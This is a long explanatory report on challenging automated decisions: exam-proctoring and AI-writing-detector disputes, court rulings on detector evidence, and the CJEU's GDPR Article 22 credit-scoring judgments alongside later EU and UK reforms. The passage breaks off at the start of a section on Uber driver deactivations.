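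According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the university had until then blamed an unstable internet connection and pointed out that no other student had made a similar complaint about skin colour. Proctorio denied any problem and cited a study by an outside firm, but the study was not public and the Institute could not check it. The university's log data did not provide a sufficient comparison of Pocornie with other students.

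The university then submitted a statistical analysis of the logs by one of its own professors, which the Institute accepted. In its final opinion, on 17 October 2023, the Institute found that Pocornie had not had more problems in her exams than other students. She had taken longer to log in to one exam and had to restart during it, but the Institute put this down to causes such as a poor connection or her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the Institute's caveat that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

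Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had analysed the professor's report for the campaigners who supported Pocornie, and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. The group also regretted, in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), that the Institute had looked at her case in isolation. The objection is serious because one person's logs can hardly show a difference between groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that the face check fails 5% of the time for light-skinned students and 15% of the time for dark-skinned ones. Over eight exams, 34% of the light-skinned students will have at least one failure, and 27% of the dark-skinned students will have none. A student with one or two failures could easily belong to either group. The difference would be obvious with 100 dark-skinned students taking eight exams each, who would have about 120 failures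 instead of the 40 expected at the lower rate.

Pocornie could not have made that comparison without failure rates by skin tone, which only Proctorio could collect on a large scale. She also could not show why the program had failed on a particular day, because dark skin, reflections on glasses, a frozen video and a dim room can all produce "face not found". To separate these causes, an expert would need the stored images and the detector's scores, and would have to rerun the check with the lighting held constant. If the lamp helped the software find her face, the logs presumably showed an ordinary successful login, with no sign that she had needed the lamp.

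Shifting the burden of proof was meant to deal with this imbalance, but the university also depended on Proctorio for information. The Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software in advance, because it had acted under the pressure of the pandemic. This was understandable, but it left nobody with a duty to publish the test that would have settled the question. According to PONT Data&Privacy, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported shortly before the final opinion that it had found Proctorio more often failed to recognise Black people.

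Pocornie won one part of the case. The university took seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*. She could prove the delay without data from the vendor. In its statement *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review how it handles complaints.

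### Two hundred zeros at UNIR

After one May exam session, about 200 students at the International University of La Rioja (UNIR), a Spanish university that holds exams online, learned that they had failed, most with zeros in several subjects. AlgorithmWatch's *200 students failed their exams* reports that the students blamed Smowl, the proctoring program UNIR used. Students had to set up two cameras, one facing them and another, often a phone, showing their hands, screen and desk from the side. If Smowl detected a missing or badly placed camera during the exam, it could mark the exam as failed.

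One student, Itsasne, saw a red light come on during her second exam and rang technical support. Staff told her they had registered the incident and it would not affect her grades, but she got zeros. Her teachers said the images looked correct, but they could not give her a pass straight away.

The cause of the zeros is still unclear, and most of the evidence comes from the students. They were eventually told that there had been a problem with the camera system, which suggests a technical fault. But another student, Laura, was told by her teacher that she had failed because her external camera was in the wrong position. Some students said the university had rewritten its instructions for placing that camera after the grades came out, and AlgorithmWatch confirmed that the manual had changed. Adela López, the vice-chancellor for students, maintained in an internal statement that the rules and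 guidelines had not changed. She told AlgorithmWatch that IT staff and teachers analyse the evidence and decide who passes, but did not clarify whether Smowl had made an error. The zeros could have come from a glitch, a stricter rule, or students setting up their cameras badly.

Reviews began only after the students organised. UNIR's rules let a student ask the lecturer for a review and then request a committee. But according to an email that Laura showed AlgorithmWatch, the university allowed a second review only if the system had failed to warn the student at the time. Under that rule, a red light would have counted against Itsasne, even though support staff had told her not to worry. Most of the students AlgorithmWatch spoke to got a review, but some still had a zero or failed again.

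Students have also challenged proctoring through data protection law. UNIR gave up face recognition after a student association complained to Spain's data protection agency, which considers the technology a disproportionate way to monitor exams. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, a distance-learning university, was sanctioned for using face recognition after a coalition, the Alliance for Algorithmic Justice, took action. The university had argued that it used the technology in only a few exams because it also graded students in person and through coursework. Mireia Orra, the coalition's coordinator, replied that if there was an alternative, face recognition was even less necessary.

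Before a remote chemistry test in 2021, a proctor asked Aaron Ogletree, a student at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, to show his bedroom to the webcam, and he did. Ogletree sued, and in August 2022 a US federal judge ruled that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches by public bodies. The case did not concern a grade or an accusation of cheating.

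### How a small error rate produces many false accusations

An AI-writing detector estimates how likely it is that AI produced a text, using features of language that often differ between human and AI writing. Plagiarism software finds the text a student copied, but a detector gives the examiner no original to compare with the student's work. Dr Bradshaw, one of the researchers, says in James Cook University's *Researchers warn AI detection tools unfit for student assessment* that nobody can independently verify the detector's estimate.

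A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags as AI-written. Suppose this rate is 1% and the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays, which are fairly favorable assumptions about its accuracy. If a university receives 10,000 essays and students used forbidden AI to write 100 of them, the detector flags 80 of the 100. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest essays. Staff therefore receive 179 flags, and about 55% of them point to honest students.

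In general, if *b* is the share of essays written with forbidden AI, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are false = *f* × (1 − *b*) / (*f* × (1 − *b*) + *t* × *b*)

With *t* at 80%, the formula gives these results:

| Essays written with forbidden AI | False flags if *f* is 1% | False flags if *f* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 83% |
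| 5% | 19% | 49% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% |

When cheating is more common, a larger share of the detector's flags are correct, but honest students are hardly any safer. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 99 of the 10,000 essays in the first row and still flags 80 in the last.

The assumption that few students use AI was out of date by 2026. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports figures from a large supplier of plagiarism software, which rated 10% of submissions as more than 80% AI-written. If the false-positive rate were 1%, at most a tenth of those ratings could be false. A correct rating can still lead to a wrong accusation, because the detector only estimates who or what wrote the text, and the student may have had permission to use AI and may have disclosed it.

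The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. A student who submits 24 essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 21% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI writing will tend to do so again, so the false flags will fall repeatedly on the same students.

### The argument that a flag is only a prompt

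Universities and vendors answer that a flag does not decide anything. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, warns on its website that the tool may misidentify human writing and should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and it recommends further scrutiny and human judgement. López described UNIR's system similarly. The argument has merit, since staff cannot question the writers of 10,000 essays but might manage 179. Ignoring cheating would also be unfair to honest students. Even if 55% of the flags are false, a careful reviewer could dismiss them before they did any harm.

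The reviewer then needs time and some other evidence. At the Australian Catholic University (ACU), students had trouble getting either, as Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. A student paramedic produced dozens of pages to show that he had not used AI. The university relied on a report that marked 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for more evidence, he got another copy of the essay without the highlighting. ACU integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

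ACU says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called this substantially overstated, and said that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals and that AI accounted for about half of the confirmed breaches. These figures are inconsistent. On the internal count, only about 600 referrals were unrelated to AI. If those produced half of the confirmed breaches, at most 600 of the roughly 5,400 AI referrals can have led to confirmed AI breaches. Either the internal count was far too high, or most AI referrals did not lead to a confirmed AI breach.

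Reviewing 6,000 cases at two hours each would keep about seven reviewers busy for a year. ACU told one student by letter that ten weeks was an acceptable wait, citing the volume of referrals and a shortage of staff. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. ACU expressed regret for the delays and stopped using the detector in March 2025. A British study, *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, also describes lecturers having to investigate cases, gather the evidence and impose sanctions while case numbers reach unprecedented levels.

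### What evidence has cleared or condemned students

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI puts the burden of proof on the university. The OIA also expects universities to show students all the evidence, including the detector's report, and to consider whether disability or a first language other than English might explain a student's writing style.

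In July 2025 the OIA published summaries of five such complaints. Five cases are too few to show how often universities make mistakes, but the summaries describe what evidence mattered. In the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, an autistic student had supplied planning notes for an essay. The detector that flagged it had previously flagged another of the student's essays, which the university accepted as the student's own work. This time the panel found misconduct without properly considering the notes, and compared the essay with earlier work that it had not fully shared with the student. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university cleared the student when it reconsidered the case.

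Many universities now hold a viva, an oral exam on the submitted work, to get evidence that does not depend on a detector. A viva can settle the matter, as when one student admitted to using AI to help write a dissertation without declaring it, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint. But a viva can also mislead. In another case, the OIA objected that a university had relied on the viva alone, had shown the student no evidence beforehand, and had asked about the subject but not about how the student did the work. The student also said that the long gap since the assignment made it harder to remember.

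A third student, who spoke English as a second language, reportedly admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found no such admission, only a remark about looking up synonyms on Google. It told the university to reconsider, although it accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help.

Invented references are harder for students to explain, since AI models are known to produce them. One postgraduate said the invented references in their essay were recording errors, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university gave the invented references great weight but did not explain why it found the drafts unpersuasive. After the OIA raised this, the university agreed to consider the case afresh.

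An American court reached a similar result mainly by examining the procedure. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero for a history essay in November 2024 after Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and advised him to object again. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal.

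In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a trial court, annulled the university's finding against Newby and ordered it to clear his record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the charge. The university had also ignored contrary results from two other detectors and denied Newby an adviser, and his appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who had made the decision. The judgment did not determine who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector works. The two other scores are weak evidence of innocence, because a student who had used AI could also try several detectors and submit the most favourable result. But they show that the detectors disagreed, and an officer who saw the conflict would have had to look for better evidence. Newby waited 14 months for the ruling, which did not include the tuition refund he had requested.

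German courts have been more willing to find against students. They accept a form of proof called prima facie evidence. *KI in Prüfungen* (Schwarz, 2026) quotes the conditions that the Federal Administrative Court set for it in January 2025. The facts must fit a typical pattern that, according to general experience, indicates cheating, and nothing in the case may make an unusual explanation seriously possible. Otherwise, the university has to prove the cheating in the ordinary way, and any remaining doubt counts in the student's favour.

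Courts have mostly relied on comparisons of style. In a case before Munich's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht München, 2024), a university said that a detector score of 71% had only raised its initial suspicion, and that professors had then examined the essay. DFN's *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024) notes that detection software played a minor part in the court's reasoning. The court gave more weight to a professor's expertise and to marked differences from other applicants' work or the applicant's own earlier work. In Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg's *2 E 8786/25* (2025), a year 8 pupil sought an interim order after his school gave his reading diary for English class the lowest grade. His teacher had noticed grammar and phrasing well above his usual level, and compared the diary with his error-filled class test on the same topic. The court refused the order.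 It likened using AI to having another person write the work, and said that pupils could use ChatGPT only if the school explicitly allowed it.

The researchers at James Cook University reject such comparisons because they introduce confirmation bias. A teacher who already suspects AI will probably find signs of it. That is a good reason for somebody else to make the comparison, but a supervised test is still useful because the pupil wrote it without help and before anyone accused him. The test is evidence that he had help with the diary, though it cannot show that the help came from ChatGPT. This mattered little in Hamburg, because unauthorised help from a person would also have been cheating. Earlier essays written at home are weaker evidence, since nobody knows how much help the student had with them.

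Two rulings by the administrative court in Kassel in February 2026 made the consequences of a finding of AI use more severe. Both students had signed declarations that they had worked without unauthorised help, one on a term paper for a master's degree and the other on a bachelor's thesis in computer science. The university failed them and barred them from resitting, which ended their degrees. According to the software vendor Acurio, the court upheld both decisions and held that an exam submission is no longer independent work after even a single undeclared use of generative AI. By June 2026 the ruling against the master's student was final, while the computer science student had appealed to Hesse's higher administrative court.

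## Credit scores and GDPR Article 22 in the EU's top court

Banks often rely on credit scores that other companies calculate. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant can question both companies and still not learn the reason. The bank knows that the score was low but not why, and the company that calculated it can truthfully reply that it did not refuse the loan.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in two cases, one German and one Austrian. Both depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions and gives many of the people affected a right to contest them. The CJEU answers national courts' questions about what EU law means but does not decide the dispute, so the claimant then has to return to the national court.

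### The gap between the scorer and the lender

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other firms with information on people's creditworthiness. It estimates how likely a person is to repay by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they did. The method is statistical, and the case did not depend on whether SCHUFA used machine learning.

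In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the claimant was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

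OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. SCHUFA argued that the court could check only whether the commissioner had dealt with the complaint, not its merits. The CJEU disagreed and held that courts may fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint. This matters where an authority is short of staff, because a court can correct a hasty rejection.

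Article 22 could help OQ against SCHUFA only if SCHUFA itself had taken a solely automated decision. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that nobody disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a score is itself a decision or only preparation for the bank's decision.

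The CJEU considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would then not have to tell OQ how it had reached her score. The bank might have to, but a bank generally doesn't have that information, so OQ would have no effective way to enforce her right to an explanation. SCHUFA would also escape the other conditions in Article 22, even though its calculation had largely settled the outcome.

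To close this gap, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when a consumer's score is insufficient.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank employee make the final decision. The Court applied the "solely automated" test to the calculation of the score, in which no person took part. The score therefore still seems to count as a solely automated decision if bank staff refuse the loan in almost every case where the score is low.

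### What "draws strongly" leaves open

Whether SCHUFA has taken a decision now depends on how another company uses the score. If SCHUFA sent the same score to two lenders, it could be a decision in one case but not in the other. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the automated decisions*, thinks the ruling leaves room for a score to fall outside Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on other factors. It hopes that data protection authorities will explain what "draws strongly" means in practice.

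Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. It refuses 192 of the 200 applicants with low credit scores. It also refuses 200 of the other 800, mostly because their incomes are too low. The score practically decided the result for the first group of refused applicants, who can use the SCHUFA ruling against the credit agency. It did little harm to the second group, who have to argue with the bank about their incomes. If a second bank refused only 120 of the 200 applicants with low scores, it would be unclear whether that bank draws strongly on the score, because the CJEU set no percentage.

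An applicant can't tell from her refusal letter how heavily the bank relied on her credit score. She would need the bank's refusal rates at each score level, which it has no reason to publish. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court had already found that lenders relied heavily on the score. Someone who starts a new dispute may have to prove this again, unless the regulator or a court demands the figures.

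### Decisions that a national law authorises

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the agency may produce it only under one of the article's exceptions, such as a national law that authorises it. Germany has a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law was enough, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are calculated.

The CJEU also set minimum safeguards for automated decisions authorised by national law, a requirement that affects far more people than borrowers. Welfare agencies usually rely on such laws. The rights in paragraph 3 of Article 22 do not cover these decisions, and the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect people. Relying on recital 71 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the CJEU held that the national law must include at least the same three rights: to have a person intervene, to express a view and to challenge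 the decision. The law must also oblige the organisation to correct inaccuracies and keep the risk of error low. A claimant whose national law lacks these safeguards can therefore argue that it does not authorise the automated decision at all.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the CJEU calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, which had found that she could not afford the contract.

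CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in assessing her. Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, entitles people to this information about solely automated decisions, as well as to the data an organisation holds on them. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that the information was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not help her understand how it had arrived at her score.

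According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the company gave her, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing. But the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The administrative court in Vienna, which later had to enforce the 2019 ruling, saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule. The court then asked the CJEU whether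 the GDPR required this much disclosure.

### Why neither a formula nor a general description is enough

The CJEU noted that the word for "meaningful" varies between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian one "relevant" and the Spanish one "significant". The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

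Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to get her result. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and, according to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The complexity of a company's calculations doesn't excuse it from explaining them. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since neither is concise and intelligible.

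Take an invented scorecard, far simpler than a real one. The phone operator requires 55 points, and the customer has 52.

| Factor | What the file shows | Her points | Points for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29 | 12 | 5 if under 25, 20 if 35 or over |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 4 | 12 if two years or more |
| District | A district with many unpaid bills | 6 | Up to 25 |
| Unpaid debts | None | 30 | 10 if there are any |

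Suppose she has in fact lived at the address for nine years. Eight months ago the city renumbered her street, and the scoring company recorded a move.

If the company tells the applicant only that it gave her socio-demographic data equal weight, she can't tell what to dispute. If it sends her only the formula, in which the score is the sum of four functions of her data, she still can't calculate her score without the bands and her own values. The company could give a usable answer in three sentences by telling her that it used her age, time at her address, district and debts, that she got 52 points and needed 55, and that she would have got 60 with two years at the address. She would then know to check the recorded time at her address, and could prove the correct figure with an old tenancy agreement.

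That last sentence is a counterfactual explanation, and the CJEU said that the Vienna court could find this kind of information sufficiently transparent. But the company could also have truthfully told her that she would have got 60 points if she had been 35, which would have left the mistake hidden. She could still have found it by asking for a copy of her data, because Article 15 gives her a separate right to check that the data are correct.

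The expert's list would have given CK more information than the Court's standard requires. With the formula, the intervals and a year of other people's scores, she or someone helping her could have recalculated the result to check whether the company was telling the truth. A short explanation is easier to use but harder to verify. The Vienna court worried that the right of access would be useless if a company could send out false information without anyone checking it.

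The CJEU only partly addressed this worry. CK is entitled to the actual credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet produced for the phone operator, and to an explanation of why it differed from the favourable one the company had sent her. But she noticed the discrepancy only because the company had told her that her credit was very good. If it had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

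### An explanation for the purpose of contesting

The CJEU held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the right to information is to let people express their point of view on the decision and contest it effectively. They cannot fully do so if they have to respond before they understand the reasons. The Court therefore found that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result in their own case. Before this ruling, the right could be read as requiring only general openness, which a company could satisfy by publishing a page about how it calculates scores.

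National courts can therefore test whether a customer who reads the company's answer would know what to argue. An answer of "equal weighting" fails this test, even if it is accurate. Reasons that name the fact and the threshold are more likely to pass than general descriptions of a model.

But CK's right to an explanation was against Dun & Bradstreet, while the phone operator had turned her down. If the explanation reveals a mistake, Dun & Bradstreet can correct the score. CK would still need the operator to reconsider, and the CJEU did not discuss whether the operator would have to offer her the contract it had refused. In the worst case, a successful challenge would only improve her chances the next time she applied, which is closer to recourse than to reversing the refusal.

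### Who examines a trade secret

Austrian law generally excluded the right of access where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state may not fix the result in advance of each case. If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The customer may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it.

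The companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their scoring methods secret, because competitors could copy them and customers who knew them exactly might manipulate their data. The Court's procedure takes this into account, since the staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy and can demand whatever information they need. The procedure also prevents a company from ending a dispute just by calling its method secret, as SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both tried to do.

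However, it requires an authority that can understand a scoring model. In CK's case, the City Council of Vienna had to enforce the 2019 ruling, but it rejected her application on the grounds that Dun & Bradstreet had already provided enough information, although the company had added nothing since losing the case. The administrative court then needed an expert to assess whether the explanation of the credit model was adequate, a question the council had already decided.

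Suppose an authority receives 500 disputes a year in which a company claims a trade secret, and each takes a specialist three days. The authority would need 1,500 working days a year, or about seven specialists working on these disputes full-time. It could reduce the work considerably by examining each company's model once and using the findings in every dispute about it. It would still have to weigh the interests in each case, but that takes far less time than working out what a model does. An authority with no such specialists would mostly have to accept the company's account of its own secret.

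### Years of litigation over a small contract

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won a final and enforceable judgment in 2019. The CJEU caused part of the delay by suspending her case for 14 months to decide SCHUFA first. The case then went back to Vienna, where the court still had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her. OQ had waited just over five years from her complaint to the ruling in her case, and SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already deleted the disputed score.

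Hardly anyone would go through a data protection authority, two Austrian courts, a city council and the CJEU over a two-year contract at €10 a month, or €240 in total, so other customers depend on the few who do. The resulting rulings bind courts throughout the EU, and the next customer can cite them in her first letter. She will benefit if the company complies or the authority acts quickly. Otherwise, she faces much the same route as CK, though with a better legal argument.

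The Vienna case also shows that winning access to information is different from winning the dispute. CK spent years seeking access alone, and in that time no tribunal considered whether she could afford the phone.

### When a person takes part in the decision

Both rulings apply to solely automated decisions. If a bank employee looks at the score, reads the applicant's payslips and regularly lends to people with low scores, the score no longer determines the outcome. Article 22 then does not apply, so the applicant loses the protection of its prohibition and the right to contest the decision under paragraph 3. She is also no longer guaranteed an explanation, since Article 15 requires one "at least" for solely automated decisions. She keeps her ordinary right to a copy of her data, including the score, and her right to have errors corrected.

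This is reasonable where the employee is careful, because the applicant can ask him about the refusal and he can change his mind. It is less reasonable where his review is only a formality and the lender claims otherwise. The applicant sees the same letter in both cases, and the lender has the evidence of how the employee worked. Courts have to distinguish real from symbolic review, and the SCHUFA ruling helps the applicant only when she can show that the lender draws strongly on the score.

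An applicant may need the explanation just as much when a person was involved. If a score based on a wrong address contributed a third of the reasons for her refusal, even a conscientious employee will probably not notice the error, because he trusts the company that supplied the score and, like her, does not know how it was calculated.

### The Commission's proposal and the Council's answer

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 kept the three exceptions in Article 22 but recast them as a list of cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

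The reordering alone would probably have changed little in practice, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The change to "necessary" would have mattered more. Regulators' guidelines interpret the word strictly, so a company can't rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Under the Commission's wording, a phone operator could have automated every refusal and used the contract the customer wanted as its justification.

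According to EDRi, the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, dropped the change in its first compromise draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February. A blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stalled a later version at the end of June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the negotiating position the member states agreed in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers pseudonymised data, AI training, cookies and security incidents but mentions no change to Article 22, which suggests that the deletion survived.

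Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can begin only when the Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart. The Commission's wording could return in the negotiations. For now, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

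The Council's position could still weaken the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in another way. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could more easily refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, and the Council's press release does not specify how far this goes. Customers get their explanations through access requests. CK had to keep asking because the answer to her first request seemed to be false. If a company could refuse such repeated requests as excessive, it would benefit from giving a poor first answer.

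### The arguments for and against loosening Article 22

Businesses complain about cost and uncertainty. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who presented the Council's position, said the package as a whole would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. But the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv objected in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification, and called this a step in entirely the wrong direction.

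The best argument for the Commission's wording is that it puts human effort where people want it. An operator that receives a million applications a year would need about 100 full-time staff to spend ten minutes deciding each one, and most applicants would gain nothing from this. If the operator automated the first decision, it would need only about 12 staff to spend two hours on each of the 10,000 applicants who contested a refusal.

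Campaigners doubt that the second stage would work. EDRi argues that the omnibus could make high-stakes automated decisions easier to justify while reducing the access rights people need to challenge them. Its examples are people applying for credit or housing and workers asking how a company assigns shifts. It also criticises the Commission for not producing a proper impact assessment. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by netzpolitik.org in *Digitaler Omnibus*, also concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

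The disagreement depends largely on whether the right to contest works when a decision is wrong. If the 12 reviewers exist, have other evidence and can reverse a refusal within days, the case for automating the first decision is good. CK got neither a quick review nor a true account of her score, even though the stricter form of Article 22 applied to her. EDRi goes further than this argument requires. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it welcomed the Council's deletions but still wanted lawmakers to reject the entire package.

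### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain has already made a change of this kind through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR. Under these articles, which have applied since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

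Organisations may now take such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law. The old restrictions remain, in modified form, for sensitive data such as health records. For every significant automated decision, organisations must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

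A British phone operator could therefore refuse CK by computer without asking whether automation was necessary. She would have a right to contest the refusal whatever legal ground the operator had chosen, whereas under paragraph 3 of the EU article that right depends on the ground. But Article 22C does not specify how detailed the information must be, and sets no deadline for the review. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could widen or narrow the rules without a new Act.

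The British text does not settle whether a credit agency makes a decision when it calculates a score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but need not follow them, because the CJEU issued them after the UK had left the EU's legal system. A British applicant could therefore face the same gap in legal protection between scorer and lender that the CJEU closed for OQ.

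### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation, even when the decision is not solely automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, except those that detect fraud. An applicant could therefore ask what part the AI played even if a bank employee had genuinely considered her case.

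The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes it less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December date covers systems listed by their use, such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that define them. If an applicant invokes Article 86 before 2 December 2027, the bank will probably reply that it does not apply yet.

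The article is also limited to AI systems, and a simple points table like the one above may not qualify as one. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant who can rely on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would use that instead.

Article 86 also places the duty on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, and assumes that this organisation takes the decision. In credit, the agency often runs the model and the bank refuses the loan. If the bank counts as the deployer, it has to explain a score that it did not calculate. If the agency does, it can argue again that it did not refuse the loan. The CJEU would have to decide whether its reasoning in SCHUFA also applies to Article 86.

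## Uber and Ola drivers and the test for real human review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a company accused of letting software dismiss people has an incentive to say that its staff checked every case. Uber said this in Amsterdam when drivers from Britain and Portugal sued over losing their accounts. A court accepted the argument in 2021, but a higher court rejected it in 2023.

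Uber and Ola run apps that match passengers with drivers. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because both companies control driver data from the Netherlands, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* by their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). A driver whose account Uber deactivates can no longer get trips or earn money through the app.

### Accused of fraud by message

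In October 2020, three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon brought the case about deactivations. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber's systems had linked one driver's irregular trips to fraud. Uber accused another of installing software to manipulate the driver app.

Uber sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud. *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that only the third driver was told which behaviour had led to the decision, and that the other three messages gave no details. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts.

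A driver told only that she committed fraud can do little except deny it. If she is also told that the accusation concerns a four-kilometre detour on a trip on 3 March, she can look for a record of roadworks on the usual route, or a text from the passenger asking her to stop at a shop.

The drivers asked Uber for more information under Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access. Uber refused, saying that details of its fraud checks were trade secrets that competitors could exploit and fraudsters could use to avoid detection. The risk of evasion is a reason to hide the threshold at which the software flags a detour, but a driver doesn't need to know that threshold to answer an accusation about a particular trip.

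### Two companies taken at their word

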